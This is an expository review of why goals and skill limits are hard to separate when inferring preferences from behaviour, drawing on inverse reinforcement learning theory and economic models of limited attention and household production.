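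*Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a poor graduate student who would rather drive but mostly walks. A program that assumes people prefer what they do most often will infer that the student likes walking. The paper's remedy is to have an automated planner generate the alternatives to each observed plan, and to reweight the observations accordingly. This works only if the planner has correct information about which options the student had.

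If the chooser always picks the best available option, it is safer to list only options that the chooser could certainly have taken. If people choose with some randomness, how often they pick x depends on everything else that was on offer, so omitting options can also mislead the analyst. Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) uses simulations to compare the damage from different errors in the list of options.

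### Dividing behaviour into a goal and a planner

People with limited skill may not be maximizing anything exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a result that does not assume maximization.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, an agent moves through a series of states and takes an action in each. The reward function R scores each action in each state between −1 and 1. The planner p maps R to the agent's policy π, so it contains all of the agent's skill, limits and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if p(R) = π. They assume the analyst knows the environment perfectly and knows what the agent would do in every state, including states it never reaches.

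Their Theorem 1 shows that even this is not enough, because for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Three compatible pairs are so extreme that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. The table applies them to a chess novice who keeps falling into simple traps.

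| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the novice |
|---|---|---|
| "Indifferent": always produces the observed policy | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and moves out of habit |
| "Greedy": takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the novice takes in each state, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves, and always succeeds |
| "Anti-greedy": takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the novice takes, 0 for any other | Hates exactly these moves, and always makes them |

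Each of these pairs predicts the novice's moves perfectly, even though nobody would seriously describe a chess player this way. Every sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart, (−p, −R), in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it again before planning, so the predicted moves are the same. For example, a player who wants to win and often blunders can also be described as wanting to lose and repeatedly acting against that wish.

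This limits what a helper can guarantee the novice. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

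To prove this, let M be the largest possible regret, and let π′ be a policy with that regret under a reward function R. If the helper's policy falls short of the best by d under R, it beats π′ by M − d. Under −R the ranking flips, so the helper's policy is worse than π′ by M − d and its regret is at least that much. Since d and M − d add up to M, the helper's regret is at least M/2 under either R or −R. For example, if one button is worth 1 and another −1, a helper who can't tell them apart could have a regret of 2. The best precaution is to choose by tossing a coin, which reduces the expected regret to 1.

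The bound applies only to the worst case. A helper with good reason to think some reward functions are more likely than others could do much better on average.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of the thing in question (its Kolmogorov complexity). Their argument goes roughly like this:

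1. Given any compatible pair, a program can produce the policy with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. Given the policy, a program can produce each degenerate pair with a few more short instructions.
3. So each degenerate pair is almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
4. The sensible pair, which credits people with roughly the wants and errors that we think they have, is much more complex than the simplest pair.
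5. So a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over the sensible one.

The first three steps are proved, at least for suitable programming languages, but Armstrong and Mindermann label the fourth a conjecture. They point out that a sensible pair has to specify how far every action falls short of the best one. In one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to get all such details right, whereas in a degenerate pair the shortfall is the same everywhere. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and with their own earlier opinions, so anyone who writes down a sensible pair has to make many choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Nobody has yet found a simple way to get from behaviour to wants and errors.

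The sensible pair is therefore likely to be complex. But step 4 requires it to be more complex than the *policy*, and human behaviour is also very complex. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour works by storing some wants and pursuing them imperfectly, because the person's brain does the same. A degenerate pair would then have to contain that whole program plus a few instructions, so the sensible pair would be the simplest. Steps 1 to 3 are consistent with this possibility.

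One argument for step 4 is that the sensible pair has to yield the biases as well as the behaviour, and nobody knows a simple way to calculate the biases from the behaviour. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows the shortest program for human behaviour either. Step 4 may still be true because brains may not divide neatly into a reward function and a planner. In that case, the shortest program would resemble neither the sensible pair nor the degenerate ones.

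Step 4 matters a great deal because a pair that is "almost as simple" can still be much less probable. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit of program, so a degenerate pair that is 20 bits longer than the sensible one is about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair is the shortest, simplicity could be enough to identify it decisively.

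The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on step 4. The same short instruction turns (p, R) into (−p, −R) and back, so there is no general reason to expect either to be shorter, just as "choose the largest" is no simpler than "choose the smallest". Choosing the simplest explanation might therefore give the right account of someone's psychology but the wrong sign for their wishes.

Program length also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the sensible pair is written "0" and everything else is extremely long. They restrict their result to languages that can briefly express the few operations used in the argument, such as applying a planner to a reward function or flipping a sign. Ordinary programming languages can do this. A language with human psychology built in could too, and it would make the sensible pair short.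 But it would also shorten the degenerate pairs, because a program can get the policy from the sensible pair and then build the degenerate pairs from that policy. At best, the sensible pair would be slightly shorter than the degenerate ones, and only because someone had built human psychology into the language.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. If the measure penalizes long running times, the indifferent planner still counts as simple, since it takes about as long to run as the policy. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use the first pair in half of the states and the second pair in the other half.

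### Why watching the agent elsewhere may not help

Even when the analyst knows the planner, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods from economics and machine learning, describes the standard example. The analyst can take any function h that assigns a number to each state, add the discounted expected value of h in the next state to the reward for each action, and subtract h for the current state. These terms cancel along any path except for the one at the start, so the agent behaves exactly as before.

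The review also notes that, for an agent who chooses with a standard kind of randomness, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's observed probability always fits the agent's behavior perfectly. This solution closely resembles the greedy pair, which rewards the novice for whatever moves the novice makes.

A second environment can remove much of this ambiguity. The expected deposit depends on where each action is likely to lead, so reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. The review cites a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments fix the rewards up to a constant, but the proof assumes the planner is known.

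If the planner is unknown, the ambiguity can remain however many environments the analyst observes. The analyst can always treat a collection of environments as one large environment by recording in each state which one the agent is in. The agent's behaviour across all of them is then a single policy, and Theorem 1 applies to it. If we watch the novice play a thousand games, some for money, some for fun and some with a coach's advice, the moves still fit an indifferent planner that produces exactly those moves. New environments are informative only once the analyst has ruled out planners that can behave in unrelated ways in each one.

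Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choices either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an observer can see an agent's utility and that the agent chooses optimally given its own model of the world. Their example is a medical AI that picks between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI knows exactly how each treatment works in its current patients, but then moves to patients whose blood pressure is held at one level by another drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on all the data so far. In the first, A succeeds in 20% of the new patients and B in 80%. In the second, A succeeds in 80% and B in 40%. The AI could hold either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

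### Skill limits as a kind of planner

The result about one-option sets is closely related to Theorem 1. Let C be the set of policies an agent has the skill to carry out, and suppose the agent's planner takes a reward function and returns the policy in C that earns the most reward. This planner is perfectly rational if C contains every policy. If C contains only the observed policy, the planner returns that policy for every reward function, which makes it Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner.

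Not every planner maximizes over a fixed set of policies. A planner does so exactly when, for any two reward functions R and R′, the policy it adopts under R scores at least as high on R as the policy it adopts under R′. A planner that maximizes over a fixed set meets this condition because both policies are in the set. Conversely, a planner that meets the condition maximizes over the set C of all policies it adopts under any reward function.

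A player who chokes under pressure fails the test. They play well in casual games but worse in a final they badly want to win, even though their casual policy would have served them better there. A fixed limit on skill therefore doesn't explain their worse play. The anti-greedy planner also fails, as does any planner that minimizes reward, unless it has only one policy available or all its available policies are equally good.

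If the analyst assumes that agents maximize within a fixed set, this rules out the planner that minimizes reward, but not the indifferent planner. It also doesn't rule out the reward function −R from the mirror image, because the one-policy set is compatible with −R as well. Every reward function is still possible, because for any R we can let C contain the observed policy and all the policies that earn no more R than it does, as we did for the rice eater. The second degenerate reward function also remains possible, even with no limit on skill, because the observed policy is optimal for an agent that is rewarded for following it.

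Under this assumption, the more policies an analyst can show to be within the agent's skill, the fewer reward functions remain possible, because the observed policy has to do at least as well as every policy in C. Behaviour under a single reward function doesn't narrow the possibilities, since it provides only one policy, which always does as well as itself.

### What kind of assumption is missing?

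Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. No amount of observed behaviour can supply these assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree in their judgments of what others want and where others go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions.

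Theorem 1 shows that the policy has to be supplemented with something, but it is less clear that the supplement has to be normative. Whether a shopper could carry four units depends on the weight of the goods and the shopper's strength. Whether the novice noticed the trap is a fact about the novice's thinking. Such facts are missing from the policy only because a policy contains only what the agent does. Asking the novice doesn't get around this, since the answer is one more action. Other questions do seem normative, such as whether a helper should respect someone's impatience as a taste or correct it as a mistake. For limits on skill, I expect most of the missing assumptions to be factual.

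Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which looking inside the agent reveals its preferences. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

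Now suppose we can read the program Alice is running. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. The first Alice clearly wants money, and the second wants Bob. So two agents can make the same choice for opposite reasons, and looking at how each one decides can show us its reason.

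This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and neither a brain nor a trained neural network comes with labels. Steven Byrnes raised this point in a comment on a post by Armstrong. He asked whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a way to turn a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases.

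Knowing how an AI system was made is more useful for ruling out options than for identifying its goal. The CoinRun researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded, but the agent still ran past the coin, so the training reward is an unreliable guide to an agent's goal. But knowing that a network has no memory of earlier frames, for example, rules out any policy that depends on them. Ruling out impossible options matters because treating them as available leads to false comparisons.

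### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers who infer rewards from behaviour assume a planner and hope it is close enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inference fails. They count an inference as successful if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

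An analyst who assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal can infer the wrong preferences if the agent departs from optimality in any way. Assuming noisy rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more probable, is safer. The analyst can then identify the best policy as long as the agent's most frequent action in each state is the best one, even if the rest of its behaviour doesn't follow the assumed formula. This covers a player who slips at random, but not a novice who usually answers an opening with a blunder. If the analyst also wants the inferred reward function to rank all policies correctly, the noisy model can be wrong only about the amount of noise.

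Any of the standard models can yield the wrong preferences if the analyst is mistaken about what the agent's actions lead to. Limits on skill often cause this mistake. For example, an analyst may assume that lunging for a tennis ball usually returns it, when for this player it usually doesn't, and so wrongly count a likely return among the player's options.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a small mistake about where actions lead can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. In 2022 they had presumed that such a mistake would do little harm. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where two functions 0.5 apart have almost nothing to do with each other. However small the mistake, they can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The same holds for small mistakes about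 how heavily the agent discounts the future.

Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. An agent that values both outcomes at 1 and an agent that values them at 1,001 and −999 both value the action at 1, so they behave alike. If the true probabilities were 51 and 49 percent, the first agent would still value the action at 1, but the second would value it at 21. Goals that are indistinguishable in one environment can therefore lead to different behaviour in a nearly identical one, and an analyst who has the probabilities slightly wrong may settle on a goal that fits the behaviour only by accident.

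These results describe the worst case over every possible reward function, including ones with enormous values that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the analyst can restrict the reward functions in advance. For instance, if the agent can care about only one transition between states, a mistake about discounting no longer matters, because the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best.

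## Inferring preferences when some options go unnoticed

Economists who study limited attention restrict how the set of options a chooser notices can change from one situation to the next, rather than what goals the chooser might have. Their work is the most developed treatment of a feasible set that the analyst can't see.

Someone may look only at the first page of search results and pick the best item there, although a better one is on the second page. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) write S for the options on offer and Γ(S) for the consideration set, the options the chooser notices. The chooser has a fixed ranking of all options, without ties, and picks the highest-ranked option in Γ(S). Without restrictions on Γ, the choices are consistent with any ranking, as they are whenever the feasible set is unknown.

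### Removing an option that the chooser passed over

Masatlioglu and colleagues add one assumption, that removing an option the chooser didn't notice leaves the consideration set unchanged. In symbols, Γ(S) = Γ(S∖y) whenever y is not in Γ(S), where S∖y means S without y. They call a Γ with this property an attention filter.

The assumption fits simple unawareness, since someone who has never heard of a laptop won't react when it sells out. It also fits many habits, such as comparing only the three cheapest suppliers. And it fits people who weigh the effort of examining each option, unless they can infer something about what the options are worth from which ones are on the list.

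Now suppose the chooser picks x from a set T, but picks something else when y is gone, although x is still there.

1. The consideration set must have changed, since otherwise x would still be the best option in it.
2. Removing an unnoticed option can't change the consideration set, so the chooser had noticed y.
3. The chooser noticed both x and y and picked x, so they prefer x to y.

Suppose a diner picks x from a menu of x, y and z. When the menu has only two of these dishes, the diner picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The choices from pairs form a cycle, so no ranking can explain them if the diner notices every dish. If the diner has limited attention and may overlook some dishes, at least two rankings can explain the choices.

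| Menu | Choice | Noticed, if the ranking is z, x, y | Noticed, if the ranking is x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | x, y | x, y, z |
| x, y | x | x, y | x, y |
| y, z | y | y | y, z |
| x, z | z | x, z | z |

The position of z differs between the two rankings, but x is above y in both. The removal argument leads to the same conclusion. Taking y off the full menu changes the choice from x to z, so the diner prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that applying this argument to every removal and chaining the results together finds every preference that the choices reveal. For any other pair, the choices are consistent with either order.

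They also prove that choices fit the theory exactly when these inferred preferences contain no cycle. With three options a cycle is impossible, because we can infer a preference only by removing an option from the full menu, and every such preference is for the option chosen from that menu. The diner's choices therefore had to fit the theory. With four options, a cycle can occur. Someone who picks x from {x, y, z} but z from {x, z} prefers x to y. If they also pick y from {w, x, y} but w from {w, y}, they prefer y to x.

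The theory can reverse a preference that seems clear from someone's choices. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that y is better for someone than x if they sometimes pick y when x is available and never pick x when y is. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket and ranks four products t, x, z, y, from best to worst. The first aisle has room for two products. The shop always puts y and z there if it has them, never puts x beside y because both come in big boxes, and adds t only if there is space left. The shopper therefore never buys x when y is in stock, and by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion y is better. But the shopper buys z when everything is in stock, x when only y is missing, and t when both y and z are missing. The switch from z to x when y is removed shows that they prefer z to y, and the switch from x to t when z is also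 removed shows that they prefer x to z. They therefore prefer x to y.

These conclusions depend heavily on the attention filter. Juan Lleras and colleagues studied a different assumption, choice overload, under which a person who notices an item on a menu still notices it when other items are removed. The diner picked x from the full menu, so they must also have noticed x on the menu of x and z, where they picked z. Under choice overload, the diner therefore prefers z to x, which could not be inferred under the attention filter.

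### Learning from consistent choosers

The removal argument works only when removing an unpicked option changes a person's choice. Someone whose choices are fully consistent may have noticed every option or only the ones they picked, and Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method then reveals no preferences at all. This is a serious gap because many people are consistent. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2023) cites four experiments in which between 33 and 78 percent of subjects were consistent.

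Freer and Nosratabadi recover some information about preferences by assuming that people notice at least two options whenever two are available. If someone picks x from {x, y, z}, they must prefer x to y or x to z, though we don't know which. If we could assume they noticed all three options, we would conclude that they prefer x to both.

An "or" of this kind becomes more useful when combined with other choices. If the same person picks y from {y, z}, they must have noticed both, so y beats z. Then x must also beat z. If x beats y, this follows because y beats z, and if x doesn't beat y, it follows from the first choice. Only the order of x and y remains open.

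Freer and Nosratabadi applied both versions to an existing experiment with ten options, which make 45 pairs to rank. With the attention filter alone, they could recover no preferences for 63 percent of subjects, and they averaged about one pair per person. With the minimum of two, they recovered at least five pairs for every subject and nine on average, about a third of what full attention would have given. Fewer than 1 percent of the subjects who fitted the original theory failed the stricter one, so the extra assumption barely reduced the fit. That doesn't show that the assumption is true, because consistent choices would fit either way.

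### When attention varies from one occasion to the next

The same person may search on a phone one day and a laptop the next, and notice different things. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives each possible consideration set a probability. It assumes only that these sets compete for attention, meaning that removing an option never lowers the probability of a set that didn't include it.

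Under this assumption, if removing b makes the chooser less likely to pick a, then the chooser prefers a to b. Removing b can't reduce how often they pick a without noticing b. So if they pick a less often overall, the drop must come from occasions when they noticed b and still picked a.

Cattaneo and colleagues describe an online customer who prefers product c to a, and a to b. She does most of her searches on an engine that lists b first, then a, then c, and shows fewer products on smaller screens. She does the rest on another engine with its own layout. Her choices are as follows.

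| Products available | Picks a | Picks b | Picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| a, b | 85% | 15% | – |
| a, c | 15% | – | 85% |
| b, c | – | 30% | 70% |

Removing b cuts a's share from 50 to 15 percent, so she prefers a to b. No other removal lowers the share of a remaining product, so we learn nothing about c. An analyst who wants a full ranking might assume a more specific model, in which each consideration set has a fixed weight and is considered with probability proportional to that weight. That model fits her choices perfectly but ranks the products a, b, c, even though c is her favourite.

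Advertisements and recommendations also direct attention. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, study what an analyst can infer about such cues from choices when the analyst can see how often each cue appears. In several versions of their model, choices set only an upper limit on how often the cues worked. For example, if a shop often displays a product that shoppers would buy whenever they considered it, but they rarely buy it, then the display rarely got their attention. Adding the assumption of Cattaneo and colleagues gives a lower limit as well.

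### Testing the theory on incomplete data

Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, so analysts rarely observe a choice from every menu. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) warn that earlier tests of limited attention on incomplete data can accept choices that violate the theory. Those tests check whether some ranking and consideration sets explain the observed choices, but not whether the theory would then allow any choice at all from the unobserved menus.

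In their example, an analyst sees these six choices:

| Menu | a, e | e, f | a, b, d | a, d, e | b, d, e | b, e, f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | e | f | d | a | b | e |

The earlier tests would accept them. But removing d from {a, d, e} changes the choice from a to e, so the person prefers a to d. Removing b from {b, e, f} changes the choice from e to f, so they prefer e to b.

The person picked d from {a, b, d} although they prefer a, so they hadn't noticed a and would still pick d without it. They picked b from {b, d, e} although they prefer e, so they hadn't noticed e and would still pick b without it. They would then have to pick both d and b from the unobserved menu {b, d}, which is impossible.

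Ordinary rational choice doesn't have this problem, since a ranking that explains the observed choices also gives an answer for every other menu. For limited attention, de Clippel and Rozen give a correct test. Suppose a person chooses different options from two menus, even though both chosen options are on both menus. Then the option chosen from at least one of the menus must rank above something that is on that menu but not on the other. The data fit the theory exactly when a single ranking satisfies all of these conditions. De Clippel and Rozen prove that no fast method for finding such a ranking works for every dataset, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. Finding one becomes easy if, whenever choices from two menus conflict in this way, the analyst has also seen a choice from a menu of only the options they share.

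### What an analyst can learn without knowing who noticed what

Some questions don't require separating preferences from attention. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) ask how much money would make up for a price rise. Suppose a private school raises its fees by £1,000, and we want to know for what share of families £400 would be enough compensation. If the fee instead rose by only £400 and every family received £400, a family that chose this school would be back in its original position, and would prefer that to having £400 and any other school on its shortlist. So £400 can't compensate it for the full rise. A family that chose another school would prefer that school plus £400 to its original position, so £400 is enough. The share of families choosing other schools is therefore the share for whom £400 is enough.

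If families' shortlists stay the same, the analyst has to know how demand responds to fees and incomes, but not which schools are on each list. If families drop schools as fees rise, Bhattacharya and Martin can only give a range.

They also show that, without more assumptions, a school outside a family's shortlist can't be distinguished from one the family considered and strongly disliked. A subsidy large enough to make the school the best option for every family that considered it could separate the two cases, because any family that still didn't choose it must have overlooked it.

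When the analyst already knows what people want, they can infer from people's choices how much those people notice. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model in which everyone has the same known ranking but people differ in how many options they can consider. Suppose there are three options and each person considers a random set of the size they can manage. Only people who consider a single option pick the worst one, and they do so a third of the time. If 60 percent of people pick the best option, 30 percent the middle one and 10 percent the worst, then 30 percent consider one option. These people also account for 10 of the 30 percentage points for the middle option. The other 20 points come from people who consider two options. They pick the middle one a third of the time, so they make up 60 percent of people. The remaining 10 percent consider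 all three.

### An observer with the wrong list of options

Most programs that infer goals from behaviour assume a list of options, without allowing that the person may have considered only some of them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* opens with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging, without noticing a cheaper pack on the shelf that has more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a liking for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

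The robot in this study assumes that people choose noisily. In its model, a person picks c from a list C with probability exp(β·r(c)) divided by the sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over every option c′ in C, where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. The researchers sorted the possible errors in C into five classes, according to how the robot's list differs from the person's and whether the best option on either list was really available to the person.

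| Class | The robot's list | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves options out | On both lists | 0.040 |
| A2 | Adds options | On both lists | −0.040 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | On both lists | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options | Only on the robot's list | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Only on the robot's list | 2.059 |

They measured these effects in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. A traveller starts in one corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner, which is worth 2 points. The traveller loses points for crossing lava and for taking extra steps. The robot knows the value of the goal but has to infer the weights for lava and extra steps from one route, which a simulated person picks as the best on their own list. Regret is how much less reward the robot gets by acting on the weights it inferred than by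 acting on the weights it would have inferred from the correct list. It is negative when the error happens to help.

The means need some caution because there were only 24 runs per class. The median regret was zero in all five classes, and a few extreme runs, one with a regret of 24.7, raised the mean for B3. B3 can go badly wrong when the person has only poor routes and picks the least bad, because that route may be the worst on the robot's list. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

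A single extra route in the robot's list can also cause regret. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot's list also had a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person had to show a long route through some lava, so the robot inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free one, and the regret was 0.666.

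That error left the robot less confident than it should have been. In classes A1 and A3, where the robot's list left out options the person had, it tended to become too confident. This happened because the robot used a noisy model of the person's choices, in which the strength of the evidence depends on the whole list. The overconfidence is therefore consistent with the earlier result that leaving options out never leads to a false comparison if the chooser is an exact maximizer, as the simulated person was.

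Suppose a shopper who cares only about price or only about quantity buys a cheap large pack of peanuts. The shelf also holds an expensive large pack and a cheap small one. If the shopper cares about price, the two cheap packs tie, and if the shopper cares about quantity, the two large packs tie. The chance of this purchase is about one half either way, so it is no evidence for either preference. Now suppose an analyst leaves the cheap small pack off the list of options. Given that list, a shopper who cares about price would almost certainly buy the cheap large pack, while one who cares about quantity would do so half the time. The analyst would wrongly infer odds of two to one in favour of price. An analyst who drew only exact comparisons from the same list would conclude that the shopper likes the cheap large pack at least as much as the expensive one, which is true whether the shopper cares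 about price or quantity.

The researchers suggest giving the robot a long list, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That seems risky when skill limits the options. The moves a novice can't find are often the best ones, so adding them to the list tends to produce errors of class B rather than A2. A list of only the moves the novice could certainly make gives A1 at worst, if the novice picks the best move they can find and that move is on the list. Mean regret was lower in A1 than in B2, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

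### Does the argument carry over to skill?

An option beyond someone's skill can affect what they do, because they may try it, whereas an unnoticed option can't. Suppose a gymnast can land a medium routine but not a hard one, and wrongly believes she can land both. She attempts the hard routine and falls. When the organizers drop it from the programme, she performs the medium one and lands it. An analyst who records only results sees her choice change from "falls" to "lands the medium routine" when "lands the hard routine" is removed. The removal argument then implies that she had noticed the hard routine and prefers falling to landing it.

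Her skill satisfies the attention filter condition, since dropping the hard routine leaves everything else she can do unchanged. The argument fails because she picked from a mistaken list of options rather than picking the best result within her ability.

If she had known her limits, she would have performed the medium routine both times, and the analyst would have learned nothing. Anyone who has a fixed set of skills and knows what it contains picks the best available option within that set, so removing an option they passed over never changes their choice. When skills are fixed, the removal argument therefore yields no preferences for people who know their limits, and it can yield false ones for people who don't.

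Impossible options can change people's choices even when nobody attempts them. Cheung and colleagues list three papers on how exposure to options people cannot choose affects what they do choose.

One way to avoid the false conclusion is to count attempts as options, similar to Hedden's proposal about decisions. The gymnast picked "attempt the hard routine", and when that option disappeared she had to pick something else, so the change is not evidence about her ranking. The theory of limited attention then applies to the attempts she notices. But her choice, like the hiker's at the creek, also depends on how likely she thinks she is to succeed.

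Freer and Nosratabadi's either-or inference carries over more easily to ability limits, provided the analyst has independent evidence of skill. Suppose a language model does task x when y and z were also on offer, and earlier tests show that it can do at least one of those two, but not which one. If the model picks the task it likes best among those it can do, then it likes x at least as well as y or at least as well as z.

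Allen and Rehbeck (2023), in *Latent Utility and Permutation Invariance*, give an infeasible option a utility of minus infinity, so that nobody picks it, whether the shop has run out of it or the shopper has overlooked it. Their method can partly identify how much weight people give to features such as price without observing anyone's feasible set, provided the hidden limits follow a stable pattern, such as having the same distribution in every period. Skill may be stable enough over an afternoon, but over months of practice an analyst could mistake new ability for a change in what people want. Like the attention filter, the method cannot represent the gymnast's fall, because nobody attempts an option with a utility of minus infinity.

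## Conditions under which goals and skills can be separated

An agent can shoot at one of two targets, A or B. It hits A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. Hitting A is worth 1 to the agent, hitting B is worth 2, and a miss is worth nothing. The agent picks the shot with the higher expected value, which is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so it shoots at A although it would rather hit B.

If an agent has a 0.9 chance of hitting target A and a 0.3 chance of hitting target B, and it aims at A, an analyst who lists "hit A" and "hit B" as the options will wrongly conclude that the agent likes hitting A at least as much as hitting B. If the analyst instead treats the attempts as the options and knows the chances, they can conclude only that hitting B is worth at most three times as much to the agent as hitting A, since 0.9 is three times 0.3.

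The analyst can learn more by gradually enlarging target B. The agent keeps shooting at A until its chance of hitting B reaches 0.45. There the two expected values are equal (0.45 × 2 = 0.9 × 1), and with any larger target the agent switches to B. The analyst, who sees only the chances and the switch, divides 0.9 by 0.45 and finds that B is worth twice as much as A to the agent.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate a goal from a planner, because the analyst is relying on more than behaviour. Separating goals from skills in this way depends on some or all of these conditions:

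- The analyst has a measure of the agent's ability that doesn't come from the choices themselves.
- When the analyst changes the agent's ability, its goals stay the same.
- When the analyst changes the payoffs, the agent's ability stays the same.
- The changes in ability and payoffs are large and varied enough.
- The analyst knows the rule by which the agent combines chances and values.
- The agent's beliefs about its own ability are accurate.

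### Without a separate measure of ability

The agent's choice depends only on its chance of hitting each target multiplied by the value it places on that target, which gives 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. Another agent might hit B six times in ten and value both targets equally. Its products are also 0.9 and 0.6, so it also shoots at A. If a larger target multiplies each agent's chance of hitting B by 1.5, the product for B rises to 0.9 for both agents, and both reach the point of switching to B. An analyst who doesn't know their chances of hitting the targets therefore can't tell which agent prefers B and which values the targets equally.

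The agent's record doesn't show how often it can hit B, because it never shoots at B. Practice shots could show this, but only if the agent tries as hard in practice. If it shoots carelessly in practice and hits B half as often as it could, the analyst will think the switch came at 0.225 and infer that B is worth four times as much as A.

Economists have the same difficulty with households. In the theory of household production, people value most market goods only as inputs, which they combine with time and skill to produce what they want, such as meals, health or the enjoyment of music. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, used this theory to argue that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in skills, prices and incomes. Skill affects behaviour through shadow prices. The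 shadow price of a meal is the household's cost, in money and time, of producing one more, and it is lower for a better cook.

Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain the same behaviour without any change in taste. Listening builds skill at appreciating music, so an hour of listening yields more enjoyment. The shadow price of enjoyment falls, and people consume more of it. In Stigler and Becker's account of heroin, past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin and its shadow price rises. If users cut back only a little on euphoria in response, they take more heroin and get less euphoria.

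Stigler and Becker say that their thesis, that tastes are stable over time and similar among people, can't be proved directly, and that economists should judge it by how useful its explanations are. One of their examples is that people listen to more music after they have been exposed to it. Marshall attributed this change to a stronger taste for music, whereas Stigler and Becker hold tastes fixed and attribute it to greater skill at appreciating music. A record of how much people listen is consistent with both explanations.

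Suppose a person divides ten free hours between music and other things. Spending t hours on music produces enjoyment S × t, where S is the person's skill. Their utility is a√(St) + √(10 − t), where a is the strength of their taste for music. Skill and taste affect the choice only through the product a√S, so the choice alone cannot separate them. A trained listener with S = 4 and a = 1 has the same utility function, 2√t + √(10 − t), as an untrained enthusiast with S = 1 and a = 2, so both spend eight hours on music. If either later spends 9.4 hours, their skill may have quadrupled or their taste may have doubled.

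Choices of inputs, such as hours and concert tickets, identify only the combination of a person's taste and the technology that turns inputs into output. To separate the two, the analyst also has to measure the output. This is easy when the output is hits on a target, but we have no direct way to measure enjoyment of music.

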